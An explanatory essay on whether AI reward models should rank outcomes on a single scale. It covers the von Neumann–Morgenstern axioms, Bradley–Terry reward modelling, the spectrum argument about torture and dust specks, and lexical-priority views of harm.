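# Should learned AI preferences allow incomparable outcomes or lexical priorities?

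## What it means to compare outcomes, and how AI systems learn from comparisons

A person prefers one outcome to another if they judge it better, or more worth choosing. Decision theory, a field shared by philosophy, economics and statistics, studies which patterns of preference are consistent and when they can be represented on a single numerical scale. These questions now matter in practice because developers train AI systems on human comparisons. People look at pairs of outputs and mark the better one in each pair. A statistical model uses these judgments to assign each output a number, and the AI system learns to produce outputs with higher numbers.

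Scoring outcomes with a single number commits the developer to the contested claims that any two outcomes can be ranked and that the rankings never run in a circle. If small goods and harms add up, it also commits the developer to the claim that enough small ones outweigh a great one. The main philosophical defence of these claims is the spectrum argument, which moves from one extreme to another in small steps that each look like an acceptable trade. Its opponents hold that some outcomes take absolute priority over others, that some pairs have no ranking, or that "better than" can run in a circle.

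### Preference and the four axioms

Decision theorists start from one relation, "at least as good as". A person strictly prefers A to B if they find A at least as good as B, but not B at least as good as A. They are indifferent if they find each at least as good as the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out four conditions, or axioms, that such a relation may satisfy.

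Completeness is the condition that any two outcomes are comparable, meaning that one is better than the other or they are equally good. Someone choosing between two investment funds can usually name the better one or say that they don't mind which they get. It is harder to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. Whether this pair is a counterexample to completeness depends on what a preference is. Some economists identify preference with choice, and then completeness follows automatically, since a person who has to choose will choose something. Most philosophers take a preference to be a judgment that explains the choice, and a person may lack such a judgment. Many decision theorists therefore follow the philosopher Richard Jeffrey in requiring only that a person could fill the gaps in their preferences without breaking the other axioms.

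Transitivity requires A to be better than C whenever A is better than B and B is better than C. Someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water should prefer tea to water. The condition can seem doubtful when different features stand out in different comparisons, as when a buyer compares cars A and B on speed, B and C on safety, and A and C on looks. The philosopher John Broome replies that the value of a fully described car cannot depend on which car it is compared with.

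For a finite set of outcomes, these two axioms are enough to guarantee a numerical ranking, but only the order of the numbers has meaning, so averaging them is meaningless. For example, two outcomes numbered 2 and 4 average 3, and two numbered 0 and 5 average 2.5. Changing the 5 to 10 keeps the order the same but gives the second pair the higher average.

The remaining axioms concern gambles, which decision theorists call lotteries. Continuity requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. For example, a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam should find some gamble between Cardiff and Amsterdam exactly as good as a certain trip to Bangkok. The axiom seems less plausible when C is terrible. Many people say that they would accept no chance of death, however small, to gain $10. Yet they would presumably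 cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, which carries a small chance of death. Much of the dispute about lexical priority is over whether to trust what these people say or what they do.

Independence is the condition that mixing the same third outcome into two options, at the same probability, doesn't change which option is preferred. Someone who prefers tea to coffee should prefer a coin-flip between tea and water to a coin-flip between coffee and water. Many people violate this condition in a problem devised by the economist Maurice Allais. They choose a sure $2,400 over a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. They also choose a 33% chance of $2,500 over a 34% chance of $2,400. The only difference between the two choices is that the second replaces a 66% chance of $2,400 with a 66% chance of nothing in both options.

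In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences over lotteries satisfy all four axioms if and only if each outcome can be given a number, its utility, such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Expected utility is the average of the utilities, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the traveller is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff has a utility of 1, Bangkok has a utility of 0.75. We can choose the zero and the unit freely, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit, and the person's preferences then determine every other utility. The relative sizes of the gaps between utilities are therefore meaningful, unlike those on the earlier scale, which only kept order. No such utilities exist for a person who breaks even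 one of the axioms.

### Two claims that share the name "incomparability"

Philosophers use "incomparable" and the related term "incommensurable" for at least two different claims, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes the terminology as unsettled.

Two outcomes are called incomparable here if neither is better and they are not equally good. The philosopher Joseph Raz imagines a person who could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, but they do not seem equally good either. If they were, a slightly better legal career would be better than the musical one, and it does not seem to be. A person with such a gap in their ranking violates completeness.

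The second claim is that no amount of one thing outweighs the other. James Griffin, another philosopher, calls the strong form "trumping", where any amount of A, however small, is worth more than any amount of B, however large. A lexical ranking has this structure. If outcomes consist of deaths and headaches, and deaths take priority, then one death is worse than a million headaches. Between two outcomes with one death each, the one with fewer headaches is better. This ranking is complete, because it ranks every pair of outcomes, and it is also transitive.

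A lexical ranking violates continuity, which requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Let A be perfect health, B a headache and C death, and suppose avoiding death has lexical priority. A gamble with any chance of death is then worse than B, and a gamble with no chance of death is just A, which is better than B. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) make this argument about an "infinitely bad" unsafe outcome in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, building on a theorem that Melvin Hausner published in 1954. Hausner assumed completeness, transitivity and independence without assuming continuity, and showed that such preferences still maximise expected utility, but each utility is a list of numbers, and two lists are ranked by the first entry on which they differ.

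Some people on online forums use "comparable" for this second idea, so that two harms count as comparable only if enough of either one outweighs the other. They may call torture and a speck of dust in the eye "incomparable" and mean that torture is worse than any number of specks, which is a definite ranking.

A single scale can also satisfy part of the second claim. Suppose each further headache adds half as much harm as the one before. The total then never reaches twice the harm of the first headache, so a death more than twice as bad as that headache is worse than any number of headaches. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that precise measurement is compatible in this way with Griffin's weaker notion of "discontinuity", on which enough of A outranks any amount of B. The single scale differs from a true lexical ranking only under risk, because on the single scale a small enough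 chance of death is still preferable to a certain headache.

### How a reward model learns from comparisons

The modern training method dates from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). Christiano, Leike and colleagues taught simulated robots and game-playing agents tasks such as a backflip, for which it is hard to write a numerical goal by hand. Contractors compared pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour, each clip one to two seconds long, and took three to five seconds per pair on average. They could answer that one clip was better, that the two were equally good, or that they could not compare them. The researchers recorded a preference as a full vote for the preferred clip and a tie as half a vote for each, and left out the pairs that the contractors could not compare.

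Developers of language models follow the same recipe with text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a textbook, Lambert describes the standard version, which is now one part of a longer training process. A person compares two responses to the same prompt. The developers take a language model and add a small output layer that returns one number, r, for a prompt and a response together. This is the reward model. They link its numbers to the human labels by the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that Ernst Zermelo introduced in 1929 and that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised in 1952:

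P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

When A and B have equal scores, the probability that A is preferred is one half, and it approaches one as A's lead grows. Chess ratings work similarly, since the gap between two players' ratings is used to estimate the chance that one beats the other. Only the gaps matter, so adding 5 to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Fitting the model means adjusting it until the labels people gave are as probable as possible.

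Suppose raters compare three responses to one prompt, with 100 comparisons of each pair. They prefer A to B 75 times, which implies a score gap of ln 3, or about 1.10. They prefer B to C 80 times, which implies a gap of ln 4, or about 1.39. If C's score is set at 0, B's is 1.39 and A's is 2.48. The formula then predicts that raters will prefer A to C about 92 times in 100.

In the last stage, the AI system writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty for drifting too far from the original model limits how much the system changes to raise its score. According to Lambert, OpenAI trained the reward model for InstructGPT, its early instruction-following model, on about 33,000 prompts and ran this last stage on 31,000.

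### Where the axioms enter

The assumption of completeness enters when raters label pairs of outputs. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, observe that the standard approach assumes a rater can always state a preference or indifference. In practice, they write, researchers treat a failure to decide as irrationality and discard it, although a rater may decline because two objectives, such as speed and safety, really do conflict. Some labelling forms don't let the rater decline. For example, an early Anthropic project used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so every answer had to favour one output. Such a form makes preferences complete by design, much as economists do when they equate preference with choice. Even when researchers discard a pair, the reward model still assigns a number to each of its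 two outputs, based on what it learned from other pairs, and any two numbers can be compared.

The formula makes the learned preferences transitive. If r(A) exceeds r(B) and r(B) exceeds r(C), then r(A) exceeds r(C), regardless of how raters compared A and C. The model also implies a stronger property, which Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) call strong stochastic transitivity in their survey *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. If A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A must beat C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. They also compare the number of pairs with the number of free parameters. Ten outputs make 45 pairs, each of which could have its own probability, but the model has only nine free parameters to fit them all.

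In the example above, suppose raters prefer A to C only 40% of the time, so that the majorities run in a circle. The best-fitting scores then predict 53% for A over B, 58% for B over C and 62% for A over C, where the raters gave 75%, 80% and 40%. Fitting the A–C result pulls the other two predictions towards 50%, yet the model still ranks A above C, against the majority. If all three majorities in the circle were 75%, the best fit would give the three responses equal scores, as it would if raters saw no difference between them.

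The single scale matters most in the last stage, because training raises the average score. Under the first set of scores, a cautious style of writing that always yields B averages 1.39, and a bold one that yields A 60% of the time and C otherwise averages 1.49. Training therefore favours the bold style, though no rater compared the two gambles. Lambert identifies the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem as the theoretical justification for a single score, and adds that measured preferences may turn out neither transitive nor comparable. In *Lecture 8* of an accompanying course, Lambert goes further and says that essentially none of the theorem's conditions hold, because preferences drift, depend on framing, can be intransitive and have many dimensions. These are good reasons to doubt completeness and transitivity, but none of them bears directly on continuity.

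Even if raters met all four axioms, the theorem and the practice would still measure the distance between two outcomes differently. Von Neumann and Morgenstern use the gambles a person would accept, while the Bradley–Terry model uses how reliably raters pick the same side. Suppose 99 raters in 100 prefer a reply without a spelling mistake to the same reply with one, and 99 in 100 prefer a reply with a safe dose of a drug to one with a lethal dose. The model gives both pairs a score difference of about 4.6. Graded labels could record that the second difference is larger, but Lambert reports that the team behind the eight-point scale, like others, reduced its answers to binary choices before training. Some systems also add scores together. Christiano and colleagues scored a clip by summing the rewards at each moment, and on such a scale enough small rewards outweigh any large one.

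### Four forms a learned preference could take

A learned preference does not have to be a single number. For example, a system might rate driving plan A 3 for safety and 1 for speed, and plan B 2 for safety and 9 for speed.

Combining the ratings into a single number means adding them at some exchange rate. With equal weights, B wins by 11 to 4. A developer who cares more about safety can give it more weight, but a large enough gain in speed will still make up for any loss of safety.

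An ordered list of numbers, the form in Hausner's theorem, ranks plans by safety and uses speed only to break ties. A wins, however fast the alternative is. A single number for each plan could reproduce this order for a fixed, finite set of plans, if safety had a large enough weight. This no longer works when the options include gambles, because the ranking violates continuity.

The third form is a set of numbers compared by what economists call Pareto dominance. One plan beats another only if it is at least as good on every number and better on at least one. Neither plan dominates the other here, so they are incomparable. Drago and colleagues use one number per objective. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory describes a similar form, in which the numbers come from several utility functions that a person has not decided between.

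The last form is a function that takes plans A and B together and compares them without scoring either one alone. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) points out that language models which read both responses at once can already express circular preferences. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) requires only that swapping the two responses flips the sign of the pair's score. The function therefore gives an answer for every pair, but its answers for A and B and for B and C don't constrain its answer for A and C.

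## The spectrum argument for putting every outcome on one scale

The standard spectrum argument runs in steps from a terrible pain to a trivial one. Each step makes the pain slightly milder but much longer, which looks like a change for the worse. If "worse than" is transitive, a long enough spell of the trivial pain is worse than the terrible one. Anyone who accepts this has to deny that avoiding the terrible pain has lexical priority over avoiding the trivial one.

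Carlson's *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox* traces examples of roughly this kind back at least to the economist Roy Harrod in 1936. The philosophers Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin gave the argument its modern form in the 1990s. Rachels's series begins with one year of excruciating agony, followed by 100 years of slightly milder pain, then 10,000 years of pain slightly milder again. After 25 steps, it ends with 10^50 years of mild pain. Temkin begins with two years of torture and doubles the time at each step until the pain is no worse than an annoying hangnail. Both philosophers found it obvious that the first outcome is worse than the last. Rachels (1998) therefore argued against transitivity. Temkin thought the case against transitivity was strong but did not finally reject the principle.

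Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, kept transitivity and accepted the conclusion. In *Torture vs. Dust Specks* (2007), he asked readers to choose between 50 years of torture for one person and a speck of dust in the eye for each of 3^^^3 people, a number equal to a tower of exponents made of about 7.6 trillion threes. Most readers chose the specks. *Circular Altruism* (2008) replied with a spectrum argument. Yudkowsky assumed that readers would rather have one person tortured for 50 years than have 10^100 people tortured for one second less. They would also rather have those 10^100 people tortured than have 10^100 times as many people tortured for slightly less time. Enough of these steps lead from torture to dust specks.

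### Pummer's version

The philosopher Theron Pummer sets out the argument so that each assumption can be examined separately. His version concerns one person's pain, in a life that contains nothing else good or bad.

The first premise, Finite Spectrum, is that a finite list of pain intensities runs from torture down to a hangnail, with only a slight difference between neighbours. "Slight" means just barely perceptible, and no greater than the difference between a hangnail and no pain. The next premise, Tradeoffs, is that for any number of years at one intensity, and any slightly lower intensity, some number of years at the lower intensity is worse. Together with transitivity, these premises imply what Pummer calls Hangnails for Torture, the claim that some number of years of hangnail pain is worse than two years of torture.

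Suppose there are 100 intensities of pain, from torture at level 1 to the hangnail at level 100, and that a milder pain is always worse than the one a level above it if it lasts ten times as long. Then 20 years at level 2 are worse than two years at level 1, and 200 years at level 3 are worse than 20 years at level 2. After 99 steps, the series reaches 2×10^99 years at level 100. By transitivity, that many years of the hangnail are worse than two years of torture. With Temkin's doubling, the same 99 steps would end at about 1.3×10^30 years. The multiplier can also vary from step to step and be arbitrarily large, because 99 finite multiplications still give a finite number of years.

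The steps need a minimum size. Ken Binmore and Alex Voorhoeve objected that the argument resembles Zeno's paradox, in which Achilles keeps closing the gap on a tortoise without catching it. If torture has an intensity of 100, a hangnail has an intensity of 1, and each step covers half the remaining distance, the intensities are 100, 50.5, 25.75, 13.375 and so on. Every step could be a change for the worse, yet the series never reaches 1. Carlson replies that the argument can use the same small drop at every step, and that this version of the premise is just as plausible. Carlson adds that people probably can't distinguish infinitely many intensities. Pummer's definition of "slight" has the same effect as a fixed drop, since he holds it constant along the list.

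Because the list is finite, a person who keeps transitivity and rejects the conclusion has to refuse at least one trade. At some point between level 1 and level 100, they must hold that no number of years at the next level can outweigh a certain number of years at the current one. Pummer sees two ways to defend such a refusal. One is that once a pain has lasted long enough, extra time adds little badness. The other is that a barely perceptible difference in intensity can count for more than any difference in duration. He finds both implausible, and this is the main reason to take the argument seriously. Someone who says that torture is worse than any amount of hangnail pain will find it hard to name the level at which the trades stop.

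### Sorting harms into classes

Contributors to AI alignment forums have debated a more abstract form of the argument. It puts two harms in the same class if each can outweigh the other, meaning that enough instances of either are worse than one instance of the other. This relation is transitive. Suppose ten broken toes are worse than a broken arm, and 50 broken arms are worse than the loss of a leg. Then 500 broken toes are worse than 50 broken arms, and therefore worse than the loss of a leg. The relation also holds in both directions by definition, and between each harm and itself, since two broken toes are worse than one. Mathematicians call a relation with these three properties an equivalence relation, which always divides things into classes that do not overlap.

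If every harm on a list belongs in the same class as its neighbour, the whole list forms one class. Anyone who thinks that no number of dust specks outweighs torture therefore needs at least two classes, with a border between two neighbours on the list. One critic offered a list that ran from 50 years of torture through 40 years, one day, a broken arm, a broken toe, a papercut and a sneeze to a dust speck. A defender of the two-class view placed the border between 40 years of torture and one day, at the point where the victim can no longer recover. The critic then filled that gap with periods of torture that differed by one nanosecond. The defender's view then implies that, at the border, it would be better for everyone in the world to suffer the slightly shorter torture than for one person to suffer the slightly longer one.

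This form of the argument assumes more than Pummer's does. The step from "ten toes are worse than an arm" to "500 toes are worse than 50 arms" is valid only if the comparison stays the same when both sides are multiplied by 50. Someone who thinks each further broken toe matters less than the one before can reject that step. Pummer's argument doesn't need this assumption, because its Tradeoffs premise covers every starting duration, however long.

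### Why the chain does not prove completeness

If neighboring harms in a chain can outweigh each other, then so can the first and last. But the first and last outcomes in a chain can be incomparable even when all neighbors are comparable, as Pareto dominance shows. Suppose three outcomes are rated (2,0), (0,0) and (0,2) on two values. Both (2,0) and (0,2) are better than (0,0), because each is higher on one value and equal on the other. But neither (2,0) nor (0,2) dominates the other, so they are incomparable.

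The spectrum argument ranks its own endpoints because all its steps go in the same direction, with each pain worse than the last. The path from (2,0) through (0,0) to (0,2), by contrast, goes down and then up. But the spectrum argument leaves many other pairs unranked. For example, someone might think that a one-level drop in intensity makes up for a duration between two and ten times as long, but be unable to name a more exact rate. This person calls one pain worse than another only if it is worse at every rate in that range.

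This person accepts all of Pummer's premises and his conclusion. By their standard, a pain that is one level milder and lasts more than ten times as long is worse, and their ranking is transitive. More than 2×10^99 years of hangnail pain is worse than two years of torture at every rate in the range, and less than about 1.3×10^30 years is better at every rate. Between those two figures, the hangnail pain is worse at some rates and the torture is worse at others, so for this person neither is worse and they are not equally bad. The ranking is therefore incomplete, although no harm in it has lexical priority over another.

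The spectrum argument is thus a case against absolute priorities. It gives no reason to think that every pair of outcomes can be ranked, so completeness needs a separate argument.

### Can intuition handle the numbers?

Many people who follow the steps still judge that no amount of hangnail pain could be worse than two years of torture. Defenders of the conclusion reply that human intuition is unreliable about quantities this large. Huemer (*In Defence of Repugnance*, 2008) made this reply about a related conclusion, that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than any given population of happy people. He argued that the opposing view rests on a bare intuition, which several distorting factors may have produced.

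Huemer describes one such factor in discussing the pain series. People tend to judge how bad an outcome is by how strongly they recoil from the thought of it, and that reaction has a limit. The thought of a billion years of pain does not feel a thousand times worse than the thought of a million years. John Broome similarly thinks that even the best philosophers can't grasp populations of tens of billions by intuition. He compares this to bridge-building, where early builders could judge a log by eye but those who worked in steel and concrete had to turn to engineering. Alastair Norcross and Joshua Greene have expressed related doubts.

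Psychologists have measured this insensitivity. Yudkowsky (2008), in *The "Intuitions" Behind "Utilitarianism"*, cites findings that people would pay only 28% more to protect all 57 wilderness areas in Ontario than to protect one, and the same to save 5,000 lives as to save 50,000. In an Israeli study, people gave far more towards treatment for one sick child than for a group of eight, although the sum needed was the same. If feelings don't respond correctly to the difference between one child and eight, they are unlikely to respond correctly to 10^99 years. People would then feel that hangnails can't add up to torture whether or not that is true, so the feeling is weak evidence.

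There are two good replies. Mogensen (2022) examines four grounds for distrusting intuitions about large numbers and finds none of them convincing: studies of willingness to pay, people's declining sensitivity to further deaths, the limits of the brain's number systems, and the stronger response to single victims. Pummer (2013), in *Intuitions about large number cases*, argues that the refusal to rank any number of hangnails as worse than torture has decent intuitive support that does not depend on grasping or imagining very large numbers. Some judgments about all numbers are clearly like this. For example, anyone can see that even numbers never add up to an odd one, however many there are, without picturing a large quantity of them. A person who thinks hangnail pain is the wrong kind of thing to add up to torture may be making a similar judgment. The studies of wilderness areas and sick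 children do not test this judgment, because they measure how people respond to particular quantities.

If intuitions about very large numbers can't be trusted, they can't directly support most of the argument's steps either. In the series that multiplies duration by ten, the tenth step already reaches 20 billion years, which is longer than the universe has existed, and the remaining 89 steps involve even longer periods. A defender can answer that Tradeoffs is a general principle about slight differences in intensity, and that people can see that it is true without imagining each period. But Pummer defends the opposite judgment in the same way.

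Voorhoeve (2008), in *Heuristics and biases in a purported counterexample to the acyclicity of "better than"*, points to a different source of error. People often choose between options by ignoring any respect in which the options are nearly alike. Neighbouring pains in the series are nearly alike in intensity, so people compare them on duration and call the longer one worse. Torture and a hangnail differ greatly in intensity, so people take it into account. Voorhoeve uses this habit to explain why intuitions about the series may form a cycle. The explanation also gives some reason to doubt the individual steps, because a person who ignores a slight drop in intensity 99 times has ignored the whole difference between torture and a hangnail.

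The psychological evidence therefore weakens the intuition against the conclusion but does little to support the conclusion. That support has to come from the principle that a large enough increase in duration, or in the number of victims, always outweighs a slight drop in intensity.

### A recent defence and the replies to it

In *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) defends a version of this principle about numbers of people. It holds that things get worse if suffering becomes slightly less intense but affects 100,000 times as many people. In the essay's example, boiling one person in water at 200 degrees is torture, boiling 100 people at 199.99 degrees is surely worse, and boiling 10,000 people at 199.98 degrees is worse again. If the degrees are Fahrenheit and the water is merely uncomfortable at 110, the series takes 9,000 steps and ends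 with 10^18,000 people in uncomfortable water.

One objection is that there is a threshold of intensity, and no number of pains below it can outweigh a pain above it. Bentham's Bulldog answers with a second series, which varies duration instead. It starts with a ten-minute pain just above the threshold. Each step replaces every pain with 100,000 pains of the same intensity that last one second less, until every pain lasts a single second. The final step replaces each of these with a ten-minute pain just below the threshold. If every replacement makes things worse, some number of pains below the threshold outweighs the original pain above it. Anyone who accepts the threshold must say either that one second less of a pain can matter more than any number of extra victims, or that one second just above the threshold can't be outweighed by ten minutes just below it. The second answer is consistent,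 but it makes the threshold seem much less natural.

Many readers objected that suffering does not behave like arithmetic. In the follow-up, *Comments on Torture vs. Dust Specks*, Bentham's Bulldog answers that the argument needs no precise measurement of pain. This is correct for the basic spectrum argument, because its premises are only that one outcome is worse than another. A reader named Raph made the stronger objection that the replacement principle already assumes the kind of scale it is meant to establish. This objection has some force, since someone who believes in lexical priority would not grant the principle for every pair of neighbouring pains. But the premises of any valid argument together imply its conclusion, so it is more useful to ask whether the principle seems true before one notices where it leads. Most people seem to find it plausible for the first few steps.

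A commenter named Elif denied that pain forms a smooth scale. Elif argued that the nervous system sorts pain into about five levels, from background noise that never reaches awareness to a collapse in which the person can no longer think. In this view, no amount of pain at one level outweighs pain at the next level up, but intensity and duration trade off normally within a level. Elif judged 10^100 years of pain at 99.99999999% of the maximum to be far worse than one second at the maximum, because both belong to the top level. Elif therefore rejected at most four steps of the spectrum argument and accepted the rest.

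This is the most promising reply in the exchange because it challenges the premise that a series of slight differences exists. The Center for Reducing Suffering, a research group, similarly points out that changes in a stimulus do not always track changes in experience. Touching an object at 200 degrees Celsius for a split second may cause no suffering, while a long burn at 100 degrees can be far worse. In the hot-water series, the pain a person feels could likewise drop sharply at some temperature, and the trade at that temperature would then be between two very different pains.

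Another commenter asked Elif to imagine holding a hand in hot water for one minute, and to say what could change within 0.002 degrees that would make the pain on the hotter side infinitely more important. Elif compared the change to a bridge failing when its load passes a limit. Avi Parrack, another reader of Bentham's Bulldog, pointed out that water heated gradually turns to vapour at a definite point. These examples show that a small change can have a large effect, but not that the effect can be infinitely large. Ice and liquid water differ in kind, but their temperatures and masses are still measured on the same scales. Suppose the top level of pain is 1,000 times as bad as the level below it. The victim would experience a sudden change, but 1,001 equally long pains at the lower level would still be worse than one at the top.

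People also differ in how much heat they can bear, which weakens the reply against the version with many victims. When the water cools by 0.01 degrees, a few people may drop out of the top level, but there are now 100 times as many people, so many more remain in it. The trade still makes things worse, even by Elif's standard. That standard gives no reason to refuse a trade until the water is too cool to put anybody in the top level.

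Elif also objected that nobody experiences the total suffering. If a trillion people each get a speck in the eye, no one suffers anything serious. This objection may work against the hot-water series and the dust specks, but it fails against Pummer's version, where one person lives through all 2×10^99 years. To resist both versions, a critic needs a claim about pain itself as well as one about separate people.

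Bentham's Bulldog also argues for trusting general principles over judgments about single cases. Suppose intuitions are right 90% of the time. A true principle that covers 100 cases will then seem wrong in about ten, so a striking counterexample isn't very surprising. This is a fair reason not to drop a principle too quickly. However, a principle that holds in 99 cases and fails in one would seem wrong in 10.8 cases on average, which is almost impossible to distinguish from ten. The spectrum argument fails if its principle fails at even one step, and counting apparent counterexamples can't settle whether it does.

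### Three ways to avoid the conclusion

The simplest way to resist the argument is to deny one of the trades. Vinding (2022), in *Lexicality between mild discomfort and unbearable suffering*, describes several views on which no amount of mild discomfort is worse than extreme suffering. A person can also make a weaker denial, holding that ten years at level 41 are worse than one year at level 40, but that no number of years at level 41 is worse than a thousand years at level 40. Bentham's Bulldog replies that, in the version with many victims, the importance of sparing one person would then depend on how many strangers in distant galaxies are suffering. Ibrahim Dagher avoids the conclusion by limiting how much badness mild pains can add up to, but still gives a probability of about 0.4 to the view that they add up without limit.

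A person may also decline to rank the two pains at some step, judging that no amount of the milder pain is worse than the harsher one without judging that it is better. Under Pareto dominance, with one rating for intensity and another for duration, this happens at all 99 steps, because every step improves one rating and worsens the other. Pummer considers such views only slightly more plausible than a direct refusal to trade. They also preserve less of the original intuition, since someone who holds one can still say that 2×10^99 years of hangnail pain are not worse than two years of torture, but may have to stop saying that the torture is worse.

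Rachels's solution was to deny transitivity. Every trade can then be a change for the worse even though the torture is still worse than the hangnails. Drawing on Temkin, Rachels suggests that different factors may matter in different comparisons, and that large enough differences of degree may become differences of kind. For example, duration could determine which of two nearly equal pains is worse, while intensity determines how torture compares with a hangnail. Pummer has argued that denying transitivity is a less attractive solution than it seems, because a closely related argument reaches the spectrum argument's conclusion without assuming transitivity.

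### What acceptance implies for a reward

A person who accepts Hangnails for Torture will find it hard to defend absolute priorities elsewhere, because similar series of small steps connect many other pairs of harms, such as a serious injury and a bruise. If enough of any harm can outweigh any other, an AI system doesn't need the ordered list of numbers that lexical priority requires. A single number is then the right form for its reward, provided completeness and the axioms about gambles also hold.

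A reward that adds up harms over time leads to the same conclusion automatically. Suppose a developer sets the penalty for a year of torture at 1 and for a year of hangnail pain at 10^-50. Two years of torture then carry the same penalty as 2×10^50 years of hangnail pain, and any longer period of hangnail pain carries a larger one. Reducing the hangnail penalty only increases the number of years needed to equal the torture. A developer who accepts the spectrum argument then only has to estimate these penalties well. If a system with accurate penalties chose a severe harm to one person over a vast number of trivial harms, that developer would have to regard the choice as correct.

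## The view that some outcomes take lexical priority

Philosophers who give some harms lexical priority reject the conclusion of the spectrum argument. They hold that two years of torture is worse than hangnail pain, no matter how long the pain lasts or how many people feel it.

Older versions of the idea concern goods. Francis Hutcheson held in the 18th century that a short exercise of virtue is worth more than the most lasting sensual pleasure, and W. D. Ross took a similar view in 1930. Derek Parfit compared two lives that one person might lead. The Century of Ecstasy is a hundred years of extremely high quality life. The Drab Eternity never ends, but its only good things are muzak and potatoes. Parfit thought every day of the Drab Eternity would be worth living, but that the Century of Ecstasy would still be the better life.

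Knutsson (2016), who finds such views plausible, separates two claims about harms. The first is that a harm such as torture is worse than any amount of mild discomfort. The second is that no amount of some good can make up for the harm. Jamie Mayerfeld holds a version of the second claim, that lifelong bliss for any number of people cannot make up for the lifelong torture of one.

If harms and goods simply add up, a person who thinks that happiness can make up for any amount of hangnail pain but never for torture must also give torture priority over hangnails. Otherwise, some amount of hangnail pain would be worse than torture, and enough happiness to make up for that pain would make up for torture too.

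Lexical views are also attractive in population ethics. If outcomes are ranked by adding up everyone's welfare, a vast enough population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one with wonderful lives. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion, and Huemer defended it. Lexical views can avoid it by giving wonderful lives priority. Baker, a critic of lexical views, attributes their popularity partly to this and partly to their satisfying the conditions in Gustaf Arrhenius's well-known proof that no theory of population ethics is satisfactory.

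### Strong and weak superiority

In *Value Superiority*, Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015) rename Griffin's two notions. They call "trumping" strong superiority, where a single instance of one good is better than any number of instances of another. They call "discontinuity" weak superiority, where some number of instances of the first good, possibly many, is better than any number of instances of the second. The same definitions apply to harms, with "worse" in place of "better".

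Someone who thinks that one broken leg is worse than any number of bruises gives broken legs strong superiority over bruises. The superiority is only weak if they think that enough bruises are worse than one broken leg, but that no number is worse than a thousand broken legs.

A lexical priority can apply to the amount of pain or to how bad that pain is. One person might say that no amount of hangnail pain adds up to as much pain as torture. Another might grant that enough hangnail pain adds up to more pain than torture but deny that it is worse. The difference matters when critics object that lexical views prefer worlds with more suffering, because only the second person has to admit that their view does.

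### A list of numbers for each outcome

Suppose there are two levels of harm, with torture on the higher level and dust specks on the lower. World A contains one tortured person and 100 people with a speck in the eye, written (−1, −100). World B contains no torture and 3^^^3 people with specks, written (0, −3^^^3). B is better because its first entry is higher.

Lists can be added entry by entry, and averaged the same way when outcomes are uncertain. The units are partly a matter of choice. Someone who uses "one torture plus one speck" as the unit of the first entry would write World A as (−1, −99), but would still rank every pair of worlds in the same order.

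The basis for such lists is Hausner's theorem, which Nakamura describes as the first lexicographic extension of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory. *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* gives a simpler derivation, which groups differences in preference into classes and uses those classes to explain the order of the entries. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2017), in *Representation of strongly independent preorders by vector-valued functions*, drop completeness as well as continuity and still represent preferences by ordered lists.

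There can be infinitely many levels. We compare two lists at the most severe level on which they differ, but with infinitely many levels there might not be one, just as there is no smallest positive fraction. A contributor to the forum debate about classes of harms solved this problem with the Hahn embedding theorem, which shows that any values that can be added, subtracted and completely ranked can be written as lists of ordinary numbers that always have a most severe non-zero entry.

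The economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that some lexical rankings can't be represented by giving each outcome a single number. Take pairs (x, y), where x and y can be any positive numbers or zero and x has priority. Suppose that some function u gave every pair a number in the right order. For each x, the pair (x, 1) is better than (x, 0), so there is a gap between u(x, 0) and u(x, 1). The gaps for different values of x can't overlap, because any pair with a higher x is better than any pair with a lower one. Each gap contains a fraction, so every x would have a fraction of its own. But all the fractions can be arranged in a sequence, and all the values of x can't. There are therefore too few fractions for every x to have its own, so u can't exist. *On the Representability of a Class of Lexicographic Preferences* (Banerjee, 2018) extends this proof to a wider family of rankings.

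The proof needs x to vary continuously. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz point out that if a ranking sorts outcomes into no more classes than there are whole numbers, we can represent it by assigning each outcome a single number, even when some outcomes are strongly superior to others. A ranking based only on the number of tortured people and the number of specks meets this condition.

### Does adding up welfare rule the view out?

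The writer Aaron Bergman argues that total utilitarianism does not by itself imply that enough happiness can make up for any suffering, though many people assume that anyone who adds up welfare must accept this. As Bergman describes it, the theory has five premises: only consequences matter, the only consequences that matter are pleasure and suffering, everyone's welfare counts equally, the value of a world is the sum of the welfare in it, and the best world is the one with the highest sum. None of these specifies what kind of thing the sum is. To conclude that happiness can make up for any suffering, a utilitarian needs a sixth premise, for instance that amounts of welfare behave like points on the ordinary number line, where enough copies of any positive number add up to more than any other number.

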